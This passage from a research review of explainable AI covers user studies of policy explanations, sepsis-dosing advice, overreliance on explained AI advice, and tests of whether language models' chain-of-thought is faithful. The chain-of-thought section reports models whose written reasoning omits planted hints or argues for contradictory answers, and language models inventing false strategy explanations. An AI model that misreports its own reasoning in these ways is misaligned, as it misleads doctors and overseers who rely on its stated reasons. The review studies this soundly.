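The participants could see what the agent did next, so they had some chance to catch errors. The researchers suggest that people either failed to notice the invented content or did not find the explanations less helpful because of it. The experiment can't separate these possibilities. No one compared the same explanation with and without the invented content, and a difference may exist even if it isn't statistically significant. The participants were also not experts making life-or-death decisions about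 patients. Even so, the result is a reason not to use helpfulness ratings to check whether an explanation is true.

The study also shows when invention is most likely. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, while others explored every room first. When both kinds would have made the same move, the language model tended to explain the move as clearing rubble. For exploring agents, it identified the strategy in 90% of these cases when given the tree's branch, but in none when given only examples. In a separate part of the study, human participants also often assumed that the agents were clearing rubble. The false explanations therefore matched what people expected, and they appeared where the agent was doing something unexpected. Doctors using a sepsis policy most need correct explanations for its unexpected recommendations.

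Correctly predicting an agent's behaviour did not prove that a language model understood it. Some agents followed a fixed route and ignored rubble and victims. Given examples, the model predicted these agents' next move correctly in more than half of cases but never gave the right reason for it.

### The written reasoning of language models

A language model trained by reinforcement learning often writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. The model that Chen and colleagues trained to choose colon cancer treatments does this. Rewarding the right answer does not ensure that the stated reasons produced it. A chain of thought may therefore not be true to the policy, even though it comes before the decision and isn't post hoc in the ordinary sense.

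One way to check is to plant a hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues used this approach in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The tester puts a question to the model with and without a suggestion of the answer. If the suggestion changes the answer, it must have had an influence, and a faithful account should mention it. The measure is

faithfulness = (changed answers whose reasoning mentions the hint) / (answers changed by the hint)

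A hospital could do the same by adding a line to 100 cancer records saying that a colleague favours surgery. If 40 recommendations switch to surgery and the reasoning mentions the colleague in 10 of them, the score is 25%. In the other 30, a doctor would read an argument for surgery based on the tumour and the patient's health, with no sign that the colleague's opinion had changed the recommendation. Because language models can give different answers to the same question, the hospital would also have to run the unaltered records several times and allow for switches that happen by chance.

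Other tests alter the model's written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier work on Claude, Anthropic's language model, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If a tester changes "the cancer has spread to the liver" to "the cancer has not spread" and the model still recommends the same treatment, that step probably did not determine the answer. But the step might have been one of several sufficient reasons, as with lactate and creatinine. Even when the answer does depend on the written reasoning, the model may have left out other influences.

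A third approach is to look for contradictions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) explains that a model may give the same answer to two questions that logically require opposite answers, and support it with a different argument each time. A cancer model might say yes when asked whether surgery is better than chemotherapy for a patient, and yes again when asked whether chemotherapy is better. At least one of the arguments must be wrong, and the model's tendency to say yes may explain both answers better than the arguments it wrote. This test needs no planted hint, so it can reveal unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions.

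Models trained to reason at length seem to give more faithful explanations than others, though far from perfect ones. According to *Lie to Me*, a test of three such models (DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32b and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking) found them substantially more faithful than comparable models without this training. That test used only one kind of hint, on a standard set of multiple-choice questions, and newer models have replaced all three. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* also found such models more faithful in general but "not entirely faithful". Earlier work on Claude suggests that faithfulness varies with the task as well as the model, so a good score on exam questions is weak evidence that a model will be faithful when explaining decisions about cancer treatment.

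A model can copy the answer suggested by a planted hint without writing anything down, but it may need written steps to work through a complicated case. Its written reasoning could therefore accurately record a long calculation and still omit a simple bias, such as deference to a senior colleague.

Many systems show the doctor only a final answer and a short justification, which is a separate text from the system's background reasoning. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the reasoning may be more faithful than the justification, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two diverge in models whose weights are public. A hospital that tests only the reasoning therefore hasn't established whether the justification its doctors read is faithful.

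## Experiments that showed people explanations of learned policies

Developers can run every test of faithfulness without showing the explanation to anyone, so these tests don't measure whether it helps people. Researchers have often left that untested. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a study with users.

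Many of these studies use games, where researchers can check participants' answers against what the policy did next or the reward it was trained on. Researchers can't check answers this way in experiments with sepsis doctors, but those experiments are closer to real medical decisions.

### Predicting the next move

Madumal and colleagues tested their causal explanations on 120 people recruited online, in four groups of 30. Everyone watched clips of a policy playing *StarCraft II*. One group could ask why the policy had or hadn't taken an action and read a short answer based on the causal diagram. Another got more detailed causal answers, and a third got answers from an older method that lists the variables an action is likely to affect. The last group saw only the clips. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the policy would do next. They got two points for a right answer,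 one for "I don't know" and none for a wrong answer.

The group given short causal answers averaged 10.90 points out of 16, and the group given no explanations averaged 8.53, a difference of a little more than one extra correct prediction out of eight. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.006), but its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 4.3 points. The other two groups averaged 10.20 and 8.97, and neither was clearly better than the group with no explanations. Answering "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so people who only watched the clips had learned very little.

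This is good evidence that an explanation can help people predict a policy, but weaker evidence that they understood the policy's reasons, because the causal diagram describes how the game works. People may have done better only because they learned that supply depots lead to a larger army and assumed that the policy would build toward one. That assumption works for a policy that plays sensibly. A policy with a strange habit, which is the kind a developer most needs to understand, would be a harder test.

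Madumal and colleagues expected better understanding to increase trust. They asked people how confident they were in the policy and how predictable, reliable and safe they found it. Average ratings were higher with causal explanations, but none of the differences was statistically significant. The paper's abstract nonetheless lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations did better.

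The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of explanations on trust, because with 30 people in each group it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more time with the policy, or that the policy may not have been trustworthy. If it wasn't, it was good that the explanations didn't raise trust. To find out, researchers would have to explain a strong policy to some people and a weak one to others, and see whether trust rose only in the strong one.

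People's sense of their own understanding was also a poor measure of how well they could predict the policy's moves. Those given short causal answers predicted the moves better than those given answers from the older method, and found the answers more complete and satisfying, but they did not report significantly more understanding.

### Identifying a policy's goal

A person can predict one move without knowing the policy's goal for the whole game. Gyevnar and Towers had proposed asking people to identify the goal instead, and Towers and colleagues did this with 100 people recruited online. They trained four networks to play *Ms. Pac-Man*, each with a different reward. One was rewarded for eating dots, another for eating energy pills and the ghosts that the pills make edible, and a third for staying alive. The fourth was penalised for every moment it survived, so it learned to lose a life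 quickly.

Participants saw a moment from a game along with an explanation of one network's behaviour, and chose which of the four goals it was pursuing. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions for each of four kinds of explanation, which gave 400 answers per kind:

| Explanation | Correct | Correct when "very confident" | Rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
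| Clip of the network in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 60.3% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of its rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 35.5% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming its next action | 28.7% | 20.8% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24.4% | 3.23 |

Only the clips helped with all four goals. The forecasts helped mainly with the network that was trying to lose a life, where people were right 50.5% of the time. It was the only network with negative rewards, so people could tell its goal from the minus sign. For the other three goals, people who saw the forecasts were right about 30% of the time on average.

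The saliency maps came from SARFA, the method that had helped chess players solve puzzles, but here they misled people in a consistent way. For each of the four goals, the most common answer was wrong. When the network's goal was to lose a life, people most often thought it was to eat dots. The comparison is a little unfair to SARFA, which is meant to explain a single move. But a user who sees a highlighted dot will naturally wonder why it matters, and these participants filled in the reason themselves.

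People's confidence was a useful sign of their accuracy only with the clips. When they read a sentence naming the next action, they were confident or very confident in 55% of their answers but got fewer than 30% right. They also rated these sentences almost as highly as the clips for understanding. A developer who relied on the ratings would have little reason to prefer the clips, and would probably discard the reward forecasts, which had the lowest ratings but the second-highest accuracy. Towers and colleagues report that two earlier studies, which used agents with different rewards, also found that people performed poorly but felt confident.

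The clips mostly show the policy's behaviour, so people who simply watched each network play for a minute might have done as well, but the experiment had no such group. The method would also be hard to transfer to a hospital. The clips come from games that the network itself played while learning *Ms. Pac-Man*, whereas a sepsis policy learns from old records, so the closest record would show what a doctor did.

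Towers and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Some participants said the instructions or explanations confused them, the study had no attention checks after the opening questions, and the networks sometimes did poorly at their own goals. Four questions per explanation is also too few to say much about any one person. These problems probably lowered the scores, but they don't explain why people were so confident in answers that were little better than guesses.

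### Explanations written by a language model

People may find ordinary sentences easier to use than charts of rewards. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model's explanations would help people predict what the simulated rescue workers from their 2023 study would do. Twenty-nine university students watched a medic or an engineer and predicted its next move, then read an explanation and predicted again.

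The explanations came from four sources. As in the earlier study, a language model wrote some from a branch of a decision tree and others from examples of the worker's behaviour alone. A fixed template put the same kind of branch into words, and a human expert wrote the rest.

Participants predicted better with the tree-based language model explanations than with no explanation. Their odds of a correct answer were 4.0 times as high, which would raise someone from 50% correct to 80%. The study found no significant difference between these explanations and the expert's, but it had so few participants that it could have missed a real one.

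The odds of a correct answer with the tree-based explanations were 14 times those with the example-based ones and 18 times those with the templates. If these ratios can be combined, someone who got 50% right unaided would have got about 22% right after reading an example-based explanation and 18% after reading a template. This suggests that the wrong kind of explanation can lead people to abandon a good guess, but it is only a rough inference, because the study did not set out to test whether these explanations were worse than none.

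The result for templates complicates the case for using them as a safer alternative to language models, because readers still have to work out what a list of conditions implies about the rescue worker's plan. If the branch checks only whether rooms have been explored, the language model's explanation can add that the engineer is ignoring the rubble for now. People seem to have needed this inference, but a language model can make a mistake in drawing it.

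Participants' preferences again did not match their performance. They predicted far better with the tree-based explanations than with the example-based ones, but did not significantly prefer them. They preferred the expert's explanations, which had no detectable advantage for prediction. In interviews, some people said they knew an explanation didn't fit the rescue worker's strategy but liked it anyway, because it could have been true of a different strategy. When the researchers asked people to mark false statements, the marks were not significantly related to where the false statements were.

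This experiment probably did not test explanations of a learned policy. Zhang and colleagues built their evaluation data from hand-written rules, so they knew each rescue worker's real intention and could easily check the explanations. But rules written by a person are likely to follow a plan that another person can put into a sentence, and a deep network may not have such a plan.

The *StarCraft II* method needs an expert to draw the causal diagram. *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026) describes a program that instead estimates the causal links from recorded games. In an exploratory study with a small strategy game, experts found the result useful for inspecting the policy's overall strategy. This is encouraging for developers, but in the experiments above, people's opinions of an explanation were often a poor guide to whether it had improved their predictions.

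### Adding reasons to a recommended dose

The professionals in the remaining experiments all work in intensive care, so their reactions may not carry over to traders or judges.

In their 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues showed 86 doctors the records of real sepsis patients on a computer and asked what doses they would give for the next hour. Each doctor worked under four conditions, with different patients in each:

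- the patient's record alone
- the record and a chart of the doses other doctors had given to patients in the same state
- the record and the AI Clinician's recommended doses
- the record, the recommended doses and a ranking of five patient readings as an explanation

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the team could measure how much each kind of information changed the dose. Doctors who saw the AI Clinician's recommendation gave fluid doses that differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors who saw only the record. With the explanation added, the difference was 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses differed by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute with or without the explanation. The chart of other doctors' doses changed the fluid dose by 70 ml an hour, which was not statistically significant.

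These shifts are probably smaller than they look. The team counted a change in either direction as positive, so two groups of doctors with identical information would still have shown some difference. It also made many comparisons without adjusting for their number. But neither problem suggests that the experiment missed a large extra effect of the explanation.

A more serious problem is that the ranking may not have explained the dose. It listed the readings closest to the average for the patient's group, one of the 750 that the AI Clinician uses. If the patient's sodium and the group's average were both normal, sodium could rank near the top even if it had nothing to do with the treatment. At best, the doctor could learn from the ranking why the patient belonged in the group, but not why patients in that group should get more fluid.

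Several doctors commented that the listed readings made no physiological sense as reasons. Nagendran and colleagues call the ranking a basic explanation and suggest that a more persuasive one might have influenced doctors more. They also suggest that doctors may already have changed their decisions as much as they were willing to in response to the recommendation alone. Doctors may not have studied the explanation much, since they spent an average of 83 seconds on a patient when they had it and 79 seconds when they had only the recommendation.

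Doctors who said the explanations were useful did not choose doses closer to the AI Clinician's. Nagendran and colleagues take this as a reason to doubt self-reports. They may be right, but a doctor might also find an explanation useful because it shows her that the recommendation is wrong, and then move away from the recommended dose. The results are consistent with both interpretations.

Doctors in the experiment also rated how likely they were to use such a system, on a scale from 1 to 5. Senior doctors gave it 2.16 and doctors in training 2.55, a difference that could be due to chance. Everyone had seen the explanations by then, so these ratings can't show whether explanations made people more or less willing to use the system. When asked what evidence would matter to their use of an AI system, doctors rated randomised trials higher than observational studies, at 3.33 against 3.01.

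### Clinicians who took only part of the advice

Average doses don't show how doctors reach their decisions. Sivaraman and colleagues asked 24 intensive care clinicians, most of them senior physicians, to think aloud as they treated four patients from hospital records. Treatment recommendations came from a version of the AI Clinician that the team had rebuilt with newer data. The team picked moments when the system disagreed with what clinicians had most often done, because advice that everyone already agrees with would show little about the system's influence.

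Each clinician decided whether to increase, decrease or maintain the doses of fluid and vasopressor. They treated the first patient without AI and the second with an AI recommendation but no explanation. For the third, they saw a recommendation and a chart of the readings that had most influenced which group the patient was assigned to. For the last, they saw five possible treatments ranked by Q-value, with colours showing how often clinicians had chosen each one for similar patients.

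Clinicians rated the AI 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale with the chart of readings than with the plain recommendation. They also rated it 1.08 points higher for helping their confidence. However, their confidence in the treatment they had chosen did not differ significantly between conditions. Cases seemed harder to them with the chart of alternatives than without AI.

The clinicians' decisions changed much less than their opinions. They chose the recommended combination about 42% of the time, whichever version they saw, and 33% of the time when they saw no recommendation. That difference is about two decisions in every 24, which is too small to show that the advice affected agreement, let alone that the explanations did.

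Everyone saw the plain recommendation before either chart, so the higher ratings might partly reflect growing familiarity with the system. Like the ranking in Nagendran and colleagues' experiment, the chart of readings was also limited because it explained the patient's group and not the dose.

The recordings show how explanations can sway individual clinicians in opposite directions while the average rate of agreement stays the same. One clinician wanted to restart a vasopressor, saw from the chart of alternatives that few others had done so, and gave fluids as the system recommended. Another couldn't see why low blood urea would be a reason to start fluids, and went against the advice. It isn't known whether either of them made the better choice.

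Sivaraman and colleagues sorted the clinicians into four groups by how they used the system:

- Seven made their own decisions throughout, though the advice sometimes gave them doubts.
- Twelve took parts of the advice and rejected, adjusted or postponed others, which the researchers call negotiation.
- Three either followed a recommendation completely or ignored it.
- Two followed at least part of every recommendation.

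The negotiators rated the advice as more useful than the others did, 4.6 against 2.8 out of 7. They may have the most sensible attitude of the four groups, but taking only part of the advice can undo the plan behind it. An explanation could show which parts of a recommendation depend on each other, but neither chart in this experiment did.

Some of the clinicians' objections had nothing to do with missing explanations. The system recommended 75 ml of fluid over four hours for one patient, which a participant compared to "sprinkling water on her". Others would not commit to a risky treatment for four hours without checking its effect. Eleven of the 24 said they would want more information from the bedside, such as an ultrasound scan or a test of how the circulation responds when the patient's legs are raised. A system that uses only recorded data can't supply that information, however good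 its explanations are.

### Unsafe advice at a simulated bedside

Festor and colleagues ran a simulation with 38 doctors that could show whether doctors reject bad advice, because the team had included unsafe doses in the advice. Neither of the previous two experiments could show this. Each doctor treated six patients in a mock ward with a mannequin, working monitors, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Of the 228 recommendations, 76 were unsafe. One was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient with leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

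Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and would have let about 13 through. In about seven of those 13 cases, the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion, which would probably have stopped the dose. Counting those cases as stopped raises the figure to 92%.

The paper's abstract compares this 92% with the 29% of safe recommendations that doctors would have stopped. This exaggerates the contrast because only the 92% includes requests for help. Doctors asked for help after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the equivalent figure for safe advice must be at least 36%. They had also asked for help in 40% of trials before seeing any advice, so they would probably have made some of the requests counted as protection against the AI anyway. Unsafe advice did, however, raise requests for help to 57%.

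Less experienced doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases, compared with 28% for doctors with at least five years in intensive care. For half of the unsafe recommendations, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the doctor's mind. Two junior doctors who had intended to stop an unsafe dose gave way. Testing an explanation only on doctors working alone at a computer would miss this pressure and the help that a senior colleague can give.

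These results reveal very little about explanations, although every recommendation came with four of them:

- a description of how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, based on their Q-values
- the predicted effect of a change in dose on the risk of death
- a ranking of the five most important readings
- the three past cases with the most influence on training

No group saw the advice without explanations, so the experiment could not measure whether explanations led doctors to stop more unsafe doses or fewer. The unsafe doses were also extreme enough that an experienced doctor could reject them on sight. An explanation is more likely to matter when a dose is questionable but not absurd, and the experiment included no unsafe doses of that kind.

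### Where the doctors looked

Even without a comparison group, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) could check whether doctors turned to the explanations when the advice looked wrong. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, they counted fixations, the moments when the eyes settle on something. Nineteen of the 38 doctors had usable recordings from eye-tracking glasses.

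Festor and colleagues found that doctors fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe, a statistically significant difference. Most of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations averaged 94 with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, which was not a significant difference. Doctors also did not look significantly more at the patient's chart or monitor after unsafe advice. They seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the dose without investigating why the system had recommended it.

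Unsafe advice may have substantially increased how much doctors looked at the explanations, or not increased it at all. The rise from 75 to 94 is about 25%, not far below the 37% rise for the whole screen, but Nagendran and colleagues calculated afterwards that 19 doctors were too few to detect a difference reliably.

The comparison is even harder to interpret because, for each patient, the safe and unsafe recommendations came with identical explanations. The team did this to avoid having to test good and bad explanations separately. As a result, the content of the explanations could not help doctors tell safe advice from unsafe, except perhaps when an explanation fitted one dose better than the other. A doctor who learned from an early glance that the explanations were uninformative would have been sensible to ignore them later.

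Eye movements are also an imperfect measure of use. After adjusting for the space each explanation took up, doctors looked most at the three past cases, yet they rated these as the least useful, at 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4. The cases contained the most text, so doctors may have spent longer on them because they took longer to read. The amount of looking did not correlate with the ratings for any of the four explanations. This is another reason not to rely on ratings alone, but it doesn't show that gaze data are better for identifying which explanation affected the decision.

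Nagendran and colleagues describe an experiment that could answer their question. It would have six conditions, combining safe or unsafe advice with a good explanation, a poor one or none, and it would need many more doctors. By the usual standards, detecting an increase from 83% to 93% in the share of unsafe recommendations that doctors stop would take about 160 unsafe recommendations with good explanations and another 160 without any. The whole simulation had 76 unsafe recommendations.

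## Experiments on explained AI advice in medicine, lending and bail

Many experiments have tested whether explanations help people recognise bad advice, by comparing right and wrong advice with and without explanations. Nearly all of them use systems that predict or classify, which are easier to study than learned policies because somebody knows the right answer.

The results may not carry over fully to a policy such as one for treating sepsis. Participants usually accept or reject a single answer, with no dose to adjust and no later steps to consider. The biggest difference is that a participant with enough skill and time could often work out the answer, but a doctor choosing a dose can't. If explanations don't help people catch wrong advice that they could have checked, they probably won't help people catch a policy's mistakes either. Where explanations did help, the benefit may have depended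 on participants being able to check the answer, so it is less certain to carry over.

### Diagnoses and drugs

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American hospital clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Each clinician saw two cases without AI and six with an AI's predictions. In three of those six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to predict pneumonia too often in patients aged 80 or over. A random half of the clinicians also saw heat maps of the X-ray areas that had influenced the predictions.

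| Change from a baseline accuracy of 73.0% | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The biased model hurt clinicians' performance much more than the ordinary model improved it. Heat maps reduced this harm by about two points, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 2.7-point increase in harm to a 7.2-point reduction. The results don't rule out that heat maps undo a good part of the damage, but clinicians who saw the biased model's heat maps still did much worse than those with no AI.

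The heat maps for biased predictions highlighted irrelevant parts of the image, so an alert reader could have noticed the problem. But about two thirds of the clinicians did not know that an AI system could be biased in this way. A clinician who doesn't expect a fault may assume that an odd heat map shows something the system detected and she missed.

Choosing a drug is closer to what a treatment policy does. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues gave 220 clinicians short descriptions of patients with depression. Some descriptions came with a recommended antidepressant and one of several forms of explanation. Overall, the recommendations did not significantly improve the clinicians' choices. When a wrong recommendation came with an explanation that gave limited but easily understood information, the clinicians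 made significantly worse choices than they did with no recommendation. People may accept simple explanations most easily without further thought.

Jacobs and colleagues counted a choice as accurate if it agreed with a consensus of specialists in psychiatric drugs. A clinician may have a good reason to depart from that consensus, so this standard has the same weakness as an expert panel's judgement of sepsis doses.

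An explanation can also add nothing. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not significant. The surgeons saw the heat maps last, so any benefit from practice would have made the maps look more helpful than they were.

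Some experiments include no wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, participants saw only correct advice. The researchers did this to keep the study to a reasonable length, and they acknowledge that real systems make mistakes. In such a study, an explanation that led people to agree with everything would look like a complete success.

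### Loans and bail

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked online workers to make forecasts from real records. In one task they estimated how likely a defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested if released before trial, and in the other how likely a borrower was to default. One group worked alone. The others saw a statistical tool's forecast in one of five ways:

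- the forecast by itself
- the forecast already filled in as the default answer
- the forecast after they had made their own, which they could then revise
- the forecast with an explanation of which facts had raised or lowered the risk
- the forecast, followed by what had really happened in that case

The tool made people's forecasts more accurate, though still less accurate than the tool's. Explaining the tool's forecasts did not improve people's forecasts further. People could not reliably judge how accurate the tool's forecasts or their own were, and they did not rely on the tool more when it was performing better. In the bail task, they responded to its forecasts in racially biased ways.

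Participants gave their forecasts as percentages, and Green and Chen scored each one by its squared distance from the outcome, so lower scores were better. If a borrower defaults, a forecast of 30% scores (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49 and a forecast of 60% scores 0.16. But one default doesn't show that the 30% forecast was wrong, since three in ten such borrowers should default if it was right. A loan officer therefore has a milder form of the doctor's problem, because she finds out how each loan ends but can judge the tool only over many loans. In bail, the record is also incomplete, because nobody learns what jailed defendants would have done if released.

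None of this shows how judges or loan officers would behave, because the participants were online workers with no responsibility for a real defendant or borrower. A judge might study an explanation more carefully or have less time for it.

In a smaller experiment on lending, Sunny (2025), in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems*, had people review loan applications with two AI systems, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. Average trust was 2.98 out of 5 without explanations and 4.22 when people could question the system, but only 15 people took part, so each of the four explanation conditions had about four. The design could have shown whether explanations helped people reject the worse system's advice, but Sunny reports only ratings, even though the software recorded every loan decision. Sunny does report that people were more accepting of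 the worse system when they could understand or challenge its reasoning, which would be a bad sign if it also affected their decisions.

### What happens across many experiments

In many early experiments the AI was much more accurate than the participants, so the best strategy was to follow it every time, and an explanation had little chance to improve on that. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by using an AI about as accurate as the people it advised. Roughly 1,600 participants either judged whether product reviews were positive or answered questions from an American law school entrance test.

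In some tasks, people working with the AI did better than either did alone, but adding explanations to the AI's answer and confidence did not improve results further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. The same thing happens in the invented 100-case example, where people rely on the AI more without judging better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that success of this kind is unusual. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations. This gap was not significantly different when the AI's answer came with an explanation. The losses were mainly in tasks where people had to choose between options, as in diagnosis.

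Much of the disagreement about whether explanations work comes from the choice of comparison. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, cite a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues as evidence that explanations improve performance. That analysis, *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable AI in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), found that people with explained advice did better than people with no advice, but it found no benefit from adding explanations to the same kind of advice. The neurosurgeons' results fit both findings, since they gained 6.0 points from a prediction and heat map together but only 0.8 from the heat map.

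*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025), a meta-analysis of 90 studies, provides the broadest estimate for trust. It found an average correlation of about 0.2 between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Differences in explainability would therefore account for only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.2 squared).

The correlation also varies widely between studies. Atf and Lewis estimate the variance of the true correlations at 0.009, a standard deviation of about 0.095. If the correlations follow a bell curve, 95% of them would lie between roughly 0.01 and 0.38, so explainability would have almost no link to trust in some settings and a fairly substantial one in others.

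There are reasons to be cautious even about the figure of 0.2. A correlation doesn't show that explanations caused the trust, because people who already like a system may also describe it as easy to understand. Atf and Lewis write that they excluded qualitative studies, but later count 30 of the 90 studies as having measured trust with interviews, observation and similar methods. They also give two different test statistics, 17.1 and 7.68, for what appears to be the same analysis. The result is good enough to cast doubt on the idea that explaining a system will make people trust it a great deal, but it doesn't show whether people should trust the system.

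### Why people follow wrong advice

Researchers have offered several accounts of why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. According to one, people treat the existence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining what it contains. A second account is that people could check the advice but don't think it worth the effort. Fok and Weld offer a third, in which most explanations give people no means of checking the answer even if they try. The accounts make different predictions:

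| Account | Effect of an empty explanation | Effect of a larger reward for being right | When explanations reduce overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of competence | Raises trust about as much as a real one | Helps only if people start reading the content | When a fault is too obvious to miss |
| Cost of checking | Little or none | Less overreliance | When they make checking quicker |
| No means of checking | Little or none | Little or none | When they contain evidence for the answer |

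In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) had thirty people use a food recommendation program that gave a real explanation, an empty one that conveyed no information, or no explanation. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. This supports the first account, but each group had only about ten people, and the researchers measured trust, not whether people followed bad recommendations.

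The second account comes from *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues. They suggest that people weigh the costs and benefits of engaging with the task before deciding whether simply to accept the AI's answer. In its simplest form, a person checks the advice when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the advice is wrong, L is what following wrong advice would cost, and c is the cost of checking. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and a mistake costs a participant £1, checking is worth up to 20p of effort. If the AI improves until it is wrong only 5% of the time, checking is worth just 5p. People may therefore check a good system less for perfectly sensible reasons, and so miss more of the mistakes it still makes.

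Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five studies in which 731 people worked with an AI, mostly to find the exit of a maze. An explanation marked the route through the maze. When the maze was easy, the explanation made no difference to how often people accepted the AI's wrong answers, because they could solve the maze themselves with little effort. When the maze was hard, following the marked route was much quicker than solving the maze, and people with explanations accepted fewer wrong answers. People also relied less on wrong advice when they had more to gain from being right.

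Fok and Weld argue that the maze explanation worked because it let people verify the answer. If the marked route goes through a wall, anyone can see that the answer is wrong without knowing anything about the AI. Explanations that list the most important features usually don't let people check the answer this way. A loan officer who learns that income lowered a borrower's estimated risk still doesn't know whether the estimate is right.

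A factory experiment supports this view. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human–AI Collaboration*, Senoner and colleagues (2024) had workers inspect circuit boards with an AI's quality score. Workers who also saw a heat map of the suspected fault averaged 96.3% accuracy across good and faulty boards, compared with 88.6% for those who saw only the score. They also found 93% of the defects, compared with 82%. The map showed workers where to look, and they could then see whether a component was missing. But a doctor can look at the highlighted area of a chest X-ray and still not know whether it shows pneumonia.

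The maze results fit both the second and third accounts, since a marked route makes verification both possible and easy. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers could give people a long list of feature scores and offer a large reward for right answers. If overreliance fell, effort would be the main obstacle. If people studied the list for longer and still followed the wrong advice, the problem would be the explanation itself. The first account may be true alongside either of the others, since a person who can't check an answer has little to judge it by except how competent the system seems.

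Few systems offer the kind of explanation Fok and Weld have in mind. Afroogh and colleagues describe Hoffman's analysis of 34 explainable AI systems published between 2019 and 2021. Hoffman sorted the systems' explanations into seven types, ranging from lists of surface features, through examples of failures and diagnoses of why a system fails, to tools that people can explore and adapt. Most systems provided the simpler types.

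A doctor can't check a sepsis dose the way a person can check whether a route goes through a wall. An explanation can expose some bad recommendations, as with the spoiled blood sample, but it doesn't let a doctor verify that a dose is right.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Withholding the advice for a while can make people think. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to find the ingredient that contributed the most carbohydrate to a pictured meal and replace it with something similar. Some participants saw an AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait, or click to ask for the advice. These interruptions reduced overreliance compared with showing the explained advice immediately.

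People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more, though they presumably needed the help less. A hospital that chose a system based on doctors' preferences could easily end up with the version that does least to catch mistakes.

In most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, and in the simulated intensive care ward, people also made their own decision before seeing the AI's advice. Researchers used this procedure to measure reliance, but it is also a way to reduce overreliance. Doctors on a real ward who see the recommended dose as soon as they open the record may therefore follow bad advice more often than doctors in an experiment.

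Planning a dose before seeing the recommendation would also add work. A policy that updates every four hours makes six recommendations a day for each patient. If each plan takes a minute, a unit with 12 patients would spend 72 minutes a day on it. A hospital might accept this, since doctors have to think about doses anyway, or it might ask them to decide first only when the recommendation is unusual. Doctors would then know from the request that the recommendation is unusual, which might be useful in itself.

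### Showing uncertainty

Another approach is to tell people when the system is unsure. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants who saw the AI's confidence followed its predictions more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. Explaining which facts had influenced the prediction did not have this effect.

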